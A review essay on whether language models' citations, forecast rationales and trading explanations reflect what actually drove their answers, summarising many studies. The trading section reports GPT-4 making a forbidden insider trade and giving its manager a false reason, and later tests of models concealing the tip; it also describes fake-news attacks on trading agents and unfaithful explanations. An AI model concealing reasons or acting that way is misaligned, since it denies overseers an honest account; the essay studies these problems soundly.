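Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its parametric memory. They found a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had followed the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

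Qwen2.5-7B answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037. When Abbas and colleagues changed the year in the passages to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of them. But when they changed the release date of the first iPhone, it gave an absurd answer, June 29, 1967, which it did get from the passages.

The main experiment used 800 questions from the ASQA dataset. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

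| Model | Claims answered from memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it had a citation.

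The rates depend heavily on how far Abbas and colleagues moved the dates. The table shows the rates for moves of 18 to 40 years. When they moved the dates by two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model is right to reject a date that is two centuries off, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence.

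The test shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, so either could have produced the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. For those claims, the test can't show whether the model first answered from memory, the passages or both.

#### An editing error and a model that noticed

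Abbas and colleagues initially changed the numbers in the passages' text but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. If the model read 2016 from the title, the test wrongly counted the answer as coming from memory. Fixing this lowered the rate of answers attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

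They caught the error because human reviewers disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause.

When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B answered 2029 but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Its responses included warnings like this in 25.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.9% for any other model. Even when the dates had moved by only two to five years, the rate was 7.9%.

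Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passages because the answers gave the false date. Without them, the model's rate of answering from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. Much stronger models would probably notice such edits more often, making the test harder to interpret.

### Why checking support cannot detect this

The usual automatic check on a citation is an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Suppose one language model reads in a passage that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and repeats the date. Another gives the date from memory and then cites the same passage. The claim, citation and passage are identical in both cases, so a check that uses only these three can't distinguish between them, however well it judges support.

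Abbas and colleagues also tested four entailment models on their data. They measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen claim from memory as less supported than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The average was 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5.

They attribute this result to the same cause, that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its memory. But their edited passages did not agree with the model's memory. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory had its number in the cited passage, so a good check of support should have rejected them. The main entailment model gave these claims slightly higher support on average than claims from the passages. The experiment therefore shows mostly that these classifiers fail to detect wrong numbers. The argument from identical texts doesn't depend on this experiment, and applies whenever the passages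 agree with the model's memory.

### Why deletion separates memory from use only weakly

To test whether the model had used a passage, Abbas and colleagues removed the passages one at a time and measured how much less likely each claim became. On the same scale, this method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at identifying claims made from memory. Removing all the passages at once scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, which removes many random sets of sources, scored only 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

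A model that has memorised the date 1037 can still answer 1037 after the passage is removed, whether or not it originally took the date from the passage. If 1037 is instead replaced with 1866 in the passage, the model has to answer with either the memorised date or the one in the passage. The comparison between methods somewhat favours substitution, because Abbas and colleagues treated their substitution results as the correct answers when scoring the other methods.

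The best signal found was how much the passages changed the model's confidence at the point where it wrote the disputed number. Its score averaged 0.79, but it mostly detected whether the model already knew the number. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, the score fell to 0.65. If the signal were used to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags would be wrong.

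### What happens inside a model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it decided whether to add a citation. They gave it a short document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. In a matching run, the document was an irrelevant fact of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time, to see which parts made the model more likely to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

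Many parts of the network contributed to the citation. Early in its processing, the model seemed to mark a name that appeared in both the document and the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose citations through a matching process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. In a further experiment, they amplified by 20% the parts of the network that favoured citing, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

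A matching process like this could explain why four pasted words can attract a citation. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how separate the two processes are. Their irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts. A document about Uganda that left out its capital would have better tested whether the model was only matching names.

A model that uses memory doesn't necessarily produce bad citations. *FACTUM* (2026) reports that correct citations went along with strong activity in the parts of the network that researchers usually associate with stored knowledge.

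### Legal reasoning and research agents

Most of these results come from small open models answering short factual questions from fixed passages. The evidence is less direct for research agents, which choose their own searches, read many pages and write much longer answers.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested longer reasoning by having seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on. They kept the facts the same and changed the authority, for example by asking about Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights instead of Article 8. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

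An unchanged verdict isn't always a failure, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In another set of US cases, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer at most 21.7% of the time, though the rest of the text may have contained all the information they needed. A fairer test used 12 contract questions whose correct answer changed when the clause did. The models changed their answers on only 50.0% to 66.7% of these, but some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

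Tests of commercial research agents tend to measure whether the cited pages support the agent's claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that did so ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. An agent could score 94% while taking many of its claims from memory and finding pages to cite afterward.

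A low support score is ambiguous too, because a model can make an unsupported claim by misreading a passage as well as by answering from memory. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did well on a leaderboard for scientific questions but poorly on whether the supplied passages supported their answers. It concludes that they answered mostly from memory, which is plausible.

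*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested the role of memory more directly, using difficult web-search questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the best answered 44.5%. When the researchers gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, the average fell to 6.2%.

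The paper takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. More than half of their queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But the fall also suggests that the models abandoned correct answers when the pages they found didn't support those answers, so the retrieved text had some influence.

The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, though people found the two sets about equally hard. Such questions make it much more likely that a correct answer came from the pages the agent retrieved, though not necessarily from the one it cites.

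An agent may also depend on documents that it has no reason to cite. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) describe an agent looking for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the answer. The first passage made the answer possible but doesn't support the claim about her party, so under Wallat and colleagues' definition it could not be a faithful citation for that claim.

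Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document that a Qwen2.5-7B agent had read and reran the rest of its search. For 35.7% of the documents, the deletion made the search worse overall, even though the document alone had not helped a model answer the question. They counted even slight worsening, so some of that share may be random variation.

Selvam and Ghosh recorded the web searches of a more capable agent, GPT-5.4, and found 113 pairs of documents in which both supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair, either as plain paragraphs or with headings and lists, and had the model write its final answer again with the rest of the record unchanged. The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), although the total number of citations didn't rise.

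The two versions contained the same facts, so a source's share of the citations depends partly on its layout. Selvam and Ghosh stress that they measured visible credit, not how much the model relied on each source.

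## Forecasts and the articles behind them

A forecasting model typically reads a few news articles, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It may have reached that probability without relying on the articles it mentions, even though they look like the basis for the forecast.

### Removing one article at a time

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to forecast by rewarding good predictions. In one question, the model has to predict where a court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. It reads the articles, reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that it is right.

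The articles seem to matter a great deal. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not, though questions whose answers are already in the news are probably easier anyway. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news made some forecasts worse, for instance when models anchored on rumours.

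Sarfati and colleagues tested which articles affected the forecasts by removing one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They ran each edited prompt three times, averaged the stated probabilities, and compared the result with the average for the original prompt.

They then checked whether the written reasoning had changed too. They scored the similarity of two texts by averaging a measure of shared words and a measure of matching character sequences. The model's wording varies from run to run, so they used the similarity among the original texts as a baseline:

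reasoning change = similarity among original texts − similarity between original and edited-prompt texts

Suppose the original texts score 0.50 when compared with each other and 0.42 when compared with the texts from the edited prompt. The reasoning change is then 0.08. A result of zero or less means removing the article changed the text no more than a plain rerun would.

The experiment produced 1,303 pairs, each consisting of a question and a removed article. The rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.22, where 1 would mean the two always rose together and 0 that they were unrelated. In 460 pairs the probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it does between reruns.

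The 23% may include cases where there was no influence for the model to leave out of its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues allowed for random variation when they compared texts, but they report no similar allowance for the probabilities. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster of about the same size twice on identical questions. The two probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples. If Eternis-Forecaster varies that much, many of its shifts of more than 0.05 would have happened with nothing removed.

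The number of articles can also affect a forecast, whatever they contain. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on each question's topic, the average forecast rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the forecaster. Removing an article could likewise change a probability because the model has less to read. A fairer test would replace the article with a neutral one on the same topic.

The probability also doesn't fully measure influence, because it is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If removing an article made the model name a different court with the same 60% confidence, the measured effect would be zero.

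### What a similarity score can miss

A similarity score measures changes in wording, which may have little to do with whether the reasoning reveals an article's influence. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but barely affects the score. On the other hand, Sarfati and colleagues renumbered the remaining articles after each removal, so a text that refers to "Article 4" might change slightly for that reason alone.

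For the same reason, the other 77% of the clear shifts can't be counted as cases where the model disclosed the article's influence. The reasoning changed, but the original text may never have mentioned the article. Also, with only three texts per prompt, some pairs will score zero or less by chance, even if removing the article usually changes the reasoning a little.

The true rate of undisclosed influence could therefore be higher or lower than 23%. Random variation in both measurements would also weaken the correlation of 0.22. The result is still good evidence that a reader can't use the amount of change in the reasoning text to judge how much an article mattered.

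A better measure would be whether the original reasoning cites the article as a reason to move the forecast in the direction that the removal reveals. A model could judge this, but it would make mistakes. It might count a passing mention as disclosure, or miss an article that the reasoning paraphrases without naming.

### Inserting a false article

Sarfati and colleagues used a judge of this kind in their other experiment, which added evidence instead of removing it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions and then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited it.

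| Effect on the forecast | Did the reasoning mention the article? | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast followed the article | Yes | 81.2% |
| Forecast followed the article | No | 2.5% |
| Forecast resisted the article | Yes | 14.7% |

In 2.9% of the questions where the forecast followed the article, none of the three runs mentioned the article. When each run is counted separately, the rate was 3.8%.

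Sarfati and colleagues warn that this rate is not directly comparable with the 23%, though it looks much better. One is a share of questions and the other a share of question-article pairs. The standards of disclosure also differ, since the model only has to mention an inserted article, but after a removal its text as a whole has to change by more than the usual variation.

The false articles also differed from the real ones as evidence. Each was written to mislead, so it probably made a strong case for a particular answer, and it often conflicted with the real articles. A model that adopts a false article's claim can hardly explain its answer without mentioning it. A real article may only make the model slightly more confident in an answer that other articles already support, so the model can easily leave it out of the explanation. The insertion test is therefore good evidence that this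 model usually mentions an article that dominates its decision, but it reveals little about smaller influences.

### Reasons that current models overstate

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar insertion test on much stronger models. They placed an invented news report above four genuine passages and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash for a stock forecast. They then had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the rationales, including its own.

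The rationale gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast in 95% of cases and included doubts about whether it was real in 6%. These models' rationales therefore also identified the dominant article. But adding the article changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in only 60% of cases. So in at least 35% of cases, the rationale gave the event as the reason even though the model had made the same decision without the article.

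This is the opposite of hidden influence, because the rationale attributes more influence to an article than can be confirmed from the decision. The article may still have made those forecasts larger, and some of the decisions will match by chance. Even so, a reviewer who saw only the rationales would greatly overestimate how often the article changed the outcome.

Zhang and Stadie also inserted genuine articles that the forecaster had not retrieved. These changed 22% of stock decisions, but rerunning a forecaster with nothing added changed 18% in a separate comparison, so random variation may account for much of that effect. The effect was clearer on prediction-market questions, where the genuine articles changed 17% of decisions, compared with 7% in runs where the forecaster had read no new article.

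In another test, the models received two invented articles that argued for opposite outcomes. Of their 614 rationales, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction of the forecast. The forecasts were typically almost twice as large as they had been without either article. Readers would expect a forecaster who notices such a conflict to become more cautious, so a rationale that mentions it is misleading about how the model responded.

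Sometimes a system's design prevents a stated concern from affecting its forecast. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt a system called the AIA Forecaster, in which a supervising model reads the forecasts of ten agents. In 29% of runs, the supervisor wrote in its rationale that the invented event had thin sourcing. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In the rest, the system reported the agents' average, regardless of any doubts in the supervisor's rationale.

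These experiments don't show whether current models also omit the smaller influences that removal tests can reveal. Eternis-Forecaster is a small model with specialized training, and it could not search for a replacement when an article was missing. Applying the 23% figure to larger models or to agents that can search would require a new test.

### What the probe added

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations, whether its answer would be correct. A related probe was better calibrated than the model. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, while the probe's estimates stayed close to the actual rates.

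They then compared how the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability shifted when they removed or inserted an article. Across all 1,792 cases, the rank correlation between the two shifts was 0.57, and their directions matched 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the stated probability moved but the reasoning did not change, the directions matched 79% of the time.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* calls the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is correct, so it would be surprising if they did not move together. Their agreement suggests that many shifts in the stated probability reflect a change inside the model, but the probe can't show which article caused a change or whether the model misdescribed it.

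The comparison with the reasoning text is also biased towards the probe. The text's correlation of 0.22 comes from removals alone, while the probe's 0.57 also includes insertions, which usually had obvious effects. Combining large and small effects tends to raise a correlation. A fairer comparison would use the same cases for both and report how much the probe's estimate varies between identical runs.

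### Answering without reasoning first

If the model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning can't have produced that answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They added an empty reasoning section after the question and articles, which forced the model to answer immediately. They compared these forced answers with the ones it gave after reasoning normally, using ten runs of each kind per question.

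On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera news, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90).

Some of the mismatches are probably random. The 8-billion-parameter model gave its most common answer in 30% to 66% of its reasoned runs, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. If the larger model varies as much, a forced answer may match its usual answer about as often as another reasoned run would.

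Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The improvement was slightly larger when the model was initially unsure. Accuracy rose from 54% to 56% on the third of questions where its first answer was most settled, from 35% to 39% on the middle third, and from 9% to 13% on the least settled third.

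The results suggest that most of these forecasts are largely set before the reasoning begins. They don't establish this for any single forecast, because a model can reach the same answer with or without reasoning, as it should when an article plainly states where the hearing will be.

A model forced to answer early has already read the articles, so they may have determined its forecast even if the written reasoning contributed very little. To test this, researchers could remove articles one at a time and force an early answer each time. If removing an article changes the forced answer as much as it changes the reasoned one, the article's influence doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

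### What human rationales reveal about accuracy

A rationale can be informative even if it didn't produce the forecast. Researchers have studied this in forecasting tournaments, where people submit probabilities with written reasons. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) looked for signs of skill in the language of 55,099 such forecasts. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that using the written reasons helped a system determine the crowd's answer, except in the last quarter of the time a question was open.

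In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament on 60 features, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. They combined the features into one score, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The correlations for older text-analysis methods were 0.06 and 0.39.

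In a sample of 5,190 rationales, human readers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the GPT-4o score. The readers strongly favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. But the comparison was uneven, because GPT-4o saw the forecast probability alongside the rationale and the human readers did not. They therefore could not judge whether the two agreed, which was one of the most useful features. In a later experiment with different questions and a different rating scale, human ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the GPT-4o score, at 0.19 against 0.16.

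None of this shows that the stated reasons produced the forecasts. A careful forecaster may settle on a number by instinct and then write a careful rationale, and both could reflect her general skill. Agreement between the rationale and the forecast does not show it either, since people who invent reasons afterwards usually choose ones that fit.

### Writing the forecast as a calculation

An agent could instead build its forecast from the reasons it records. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, a method for doing this with yes-or-no questions. The agent first estimates a base probability, using a quantitative model if one suits the question. It then searches for developments that the estimate leaves out and gives each one a multiplier.

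The multipliers apply to odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. In theory, each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the answer were yes, divided by how probable it would be if the answer were no. A multiplier above 1 favours yes and one below 1 favours no. The final odds and probability are:

o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

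p = o / (1 + o)

o₀ is the base odds and each LR is a multiplier. Multiplying them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Two reports about the same market fall should not count as separate evidence, so the instructions require the agent to merge factors with the same cause.

In one example, GPT-5.4 forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It started from a price of $296.71, assumed a typical daily move of about 1.5%, and treated a rise and a fall as about equally likely. This gave a base probability of 0.236.

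| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | – | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| Stock-index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 0.207 |
| The shares had repeatedly failed to stay above $300 | 0.78 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 0.186 |

The agent reported 0.19, and the shares closed below $300. Three research agents that explained their forecasts in prose gave 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43.

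The method also did better across 562 Polymarket questions. With GPT-5.4, its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.134 for an agent that searched and then chose a probability freely. Most of the accuracy came from the base, at least on questions about whether a price would pass a threshold. On 369 of those, the base alone scored 0.098, and adding the news factors improved the score only to 0.094.

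### Does the arithmetic show the cause?

A reviewer can easily recompute the Apple forecast, and the numbers are consistent, but this doesn't show that the agent derived the probability from its evidence. The model fills in every field of AuditForecast's output form, including the base, the multipliers and the final probability. If the model had already settled on 19%, it would only have needed to choose multipliers whose product was about 0.75.

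The developer could remove part of this doubt by having ordinary software calculate the final probability from the logged base and multipliers, so that those numbers determine the forecast. A reviewer would still need to know how the agent chose the multipliers, because it could choose a multiplier of 0.85 first and look for a reason afterwards.

How the agent divides up its evidence seems to influence its forecast. When Cao and colleagues dropped the rule about merging related factors, the agent kept an average of 2.62 factors instead of 1.12 on questions where the rule had led to a merger. Its forecasts moved further from the base and became less accurate.

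But a numerical format does not guarantee a meaningful calculation. Cao and colleagues also asked agents to list evidence with weights and combine the weights however they liked. The agents almost always started from 0.50, whatever the question, and added or subtracted the weights. In one case, the agent correctly subtracted 0.13 to get 0.37 but had given no reason to start from 0.50.

The log can also omit evidence that the agent read. In stock forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026, the agents' search summaries often mentioned news of a ceasefire involving Iran, which was a major cause of the market's rise, but only about half of the forecasts listed it as a factor. For the others, we can't tell from the log whether the news had no effect or influenced the multiplier for another factor.

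Cao and colleagues had a model compare the logged factors with what happened later. In the model's ratings, 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% had a reasonable size. This comparison tests whether later events support the factors, but not whether the factors drove the forecasts.

The agents were also fairly consistent. When Cao and colleagues ran 50 questions five times each, factors that recurred in different words usually had the same direction. For GPT-5.4, this was true of 86% of the groups of recurring factors. But an agent that invents its reasons after deciding could invent similar ones every time.

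No experiment in the paper removes a piece of evidence and reruns the forecast, though the log would make such a test unusually precise. In the Apple example, removing the news about futures should remove the 0.85 multiplier and, if nothing else changes, raise the forecast from 0.186 to 0.212. A prose rationale calling the futures "a modest negative" would give no specific number to check.

That predicted change is small compared with the variation between runs. GPT-5.4's forecasts for the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.041, so a reviewer would need roughly 40 runs with the futures news and 40 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The base probability is much easier to test. Changing Apple's starting price to $299 and leaving the volatility alone should raise it from about 0.24 to 0.41, which would be clear within a few runs.

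## Trading decisions and their stated reasons

A trade leaves behind more evidence than a forecast does, because a broker or exchange also keeps a record of it. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-FIN, a simulated stock market with a typical order format. For each order, the agent gives the share, whether to buy or sell it, the amount, a short reason and a confidence figure between 0 and 1. The agent writes all these fields itself, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere for independent evidence.

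| What remains after a trade | Who produces it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dated inputs | The data feed and the harness | What had reached the agent |
| Notes and stored beliefs | The agent | What it could read back later |
| Reason and confidence | The agent | What it claimed |
| Order | The agent, with a copy in the harness's log | What it tried to do |
| Fill (the trade as executed) | The broker or exchange | What actually happened |

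Ren and colleagues describe a fictional agent that reads a doctored headline about an upgrade of Nvidia. It saves the note "NVDA outlook positive" and reads the note back before placing two orders. The agent's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the second order was only partly filled. By the second order, the agent's note has also become one of its inputs, so even a log of dated inputs can contain the agent's own claims.

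An order can also change before it reaches the market. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a test environment in which a risk check can shrink or block an order. In a test with 51 US shares, models gave reasons for holding shares that tend to move together, and the risk check cut those positions. In such cases, the agent's reason explains the trade it proposed but not the changes the risk check made to it.

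An agent's stated confidence often determines the size of its trade. Across the ten models in KTD-FIN, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from about 25 to 43 percentage points. Stated confidence is therefore a poor predictor of a trade's outcome, and it does not show whether the accompanying reason is true.

In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. The models gave a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan with each order. Ren and colleagues report that most of the models lost money, that their confidence did not track their performance, and that in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. One test is not enough to tell how often this happens. Outsiders can check the trades on a public blockchain, but it does not record why the models made them.

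### The insider tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an AI investment manager in a simulated company. While under pressure to perform, it received a tip about an unannounced merger. Company policy forbade trading on such tips. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 usually made the illegal trade and then, in most cases, gave its manager a different reason for it. The firmest instruction to obey the law made such trades very rare but did not eliminate them.

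The tip was in the model's context, so it was available, but that doesn't show how much it contributed to the purchase. A reviewer could find that out by comparing runs with and without the tip. Even if Alpha had other grounds for buying, a report that left out the tip would mislead the manager about what Alpha knew.

Later researchers used the simulation to test methods of detecting deception, but some questioned whether it suited that purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model is in effect playing a character with an elaborate persona, so it is unclear whether the character's lies are strategic deception by the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, adds that the prompt supplied Alpha's role and objective. The experiment also recorded only the answers the model happened to produce, with fairly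 high randomness. Once the model wrote something evasive, that text became part of its context and could influence everything it wrote afterwards.

These are good objections to the claim that GPT-4 had deceptive aims of its own. They matter much less to the manager, because the report omits the tip whether the omission came from scheming, role-playing or chance.

Shkolnikov recreated the situation with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. With open models, a researcher can measure how strongly the model favours each answer before it picks one. After Alpha had traded on the tip, Shkolnikov asked it whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In some runs the prompt stated that the manager, Amy, already knew about the tip, and in others that she knew only what Alpha reported.

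When Amy knew nothing about the tip, Gemma's preference for concealing it rose by an average of 33 percentage points and Qwen's by 13. The increases depended heavily on how the question was worded. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

This is an intervention, so it is good evidence that the answer depended partly on what the reader already knew. A reviewer could test a real agent the same way by asking it to explain one trade to several readers, such as a manager who has seen the inputs and one who hasn't. If the main reason changes with the reader, at least one explanation is incomplete.

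Shkolnikov also tested whether a motive was enough to produce concealment. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and warned that disclosing the tip would forfeit them. Another added the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. GPT-4 had no direct instruction to lie in 2023, so its behaviour and theirs may not be good guides to each other.

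### Fake ratings and fake news

Giving an agent a fake input is a more direct way to find out what influences its trades. Fin-Bias, a 2026 study by Xiaoyu Hu and Jinman Zhao, examined how models respond to analysts' ratings in the reports they read. According to Ren and colleagues, the models largely copied whatever rating appeared, even a fake one.

The fake ratings make this convincing. A model's decision might match a genuine analyst's rating simply because both are based on the same earnings figures, but those figures can't explain why the model follows an invented rating. If its stated rationale then cites only the earnings, it omits a cause of the decision.

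Copying a rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since an investor with little other information might sensibly defer to an analyst. The finding also doesn't establish that the models concealed the rating's influence, because it concerns what influenced the decisions. A model that wrote "I am following the analyst's rating" would be copying and explaining itself accurately. Models don't always follow others, either. In experiments by Federal Reserve researchers, model-based traders herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Ren and colleagues note that the settings differ, and nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

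Inputs can also reach a decision without changing it. AutoRedTrader generated fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. Ren and colleagues report that 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. If both figures are shares of all the fake items, about six in ten of those that reached the decision did not change the trade, so a reviewer who assumed that the agent had acted on every fake item it considered would usually have been wrong.

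Saeed AlMarri and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations with measurements of what affected their answers. The models classified financial cases described by a table of figures and explained how each figure had affected the result. The researchers measured the effects with SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. If a model names the borrower's income as its main reason for classifying a loan as risky, but changing the income hardly affects its answer and changing the size of the loan affects it a lot, the explanation is wrong. They report that the models' explanations did not match the measured effects.

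Slovic's stockbrokers had the same problem, and the same explanations may apply. "Important" is ambiguous, and when figures are closely related, it is hard to tell how much each one influenced a decision. The models' task was also simpler than trading, because they received a fixed table and didn't choose what to read.

### Hiding the company's name

If an agent gives reasons that are not in its inputs, those reasons probably came from parametric memory. Zhu and colleagues designed KTD-FIN to make such reasons easy to spot. The agents traded shares in China's CSI300 index using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. They received no news, company accounts or analysts' reports.

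Step-3.5-Flash traded under four conditions. It saw either real company identifiers and dates, or anonymous labels in place of the identifiers, the dates or both. The other nine models traded only with both replaced, so the comparison of rationales applies only to Step-3.5-Flash.

When everything was visible, Step-3.5-Flash called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power a "defensive utility". When everything was hidden, it justified its trades with the recent returns and volatility of shares labelled "asset_0006" or "asset_0013". When only the dates were hidden, its reasons still referred to the companies' businesses. For example, it recommended one share partly because of the value of the rare-earth sector.

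The company stories must have come from memory, because prices and volumes don't reveal that a company makes liquor. One of the other examples is less convincing. In its reason for buying SMIC, a chipmaker, the model mentioned a large rise on 18 October. Dates were visible in that condition, and a dated price history would show a large rise, although Zhu and colleagues say the model couldn't have found this date in the price data.

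Showing that memory drove the trades is much harder. An agent that can't see a company's name can't write about its business, so hiding the name had to change the rationale whether or not it changed the decision. The stated reason for buying Moutai also included its low volatility and a 15.2% rise over five days. The model may have chosen the share for those figures and mentioned the liquor business even though it didn't influence the choice.

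Comparing the portfolios would help show whether the stories influenced the trades. If the model bought mostly the same shares on the same days with and without the names, the stories probably had little influence. When the model could look up market data with tools, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates and −1.83% without them, but two very different portfolios could produce such similar returns.

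Another test isolated the effect of the share identifiers by giving the model only a list of them and the state of its account, with no price data. With real identifiers and dates, the model traded, for a median return of −0.16%. With anonymous ones, it kept its money in cash. The identifiers were probably enough to make the model trade without price data, though they may have mattered less when it also had prices.

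Even if the stories did influence the trades, that wouldn't be look-ahead leakage, because any investor in 2024 could have known that Moutai was a leading liquor company. A reviewer should worry more about a model that has memorized the share's later price movements, and a rationale about liquor isn't evidence of that.

The most troubling rationales came from runs that hid the company identifiers but not the dates. The model wrote that one anonymous share's "fundamental support remains strong" and that another's "current valuation is reasonable". It had no company accounts to judge this from, and it probably couldn't recognize the companies from their price histories. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify shares with both names and dates hidden, none got more than 3.0% right on the first guess.

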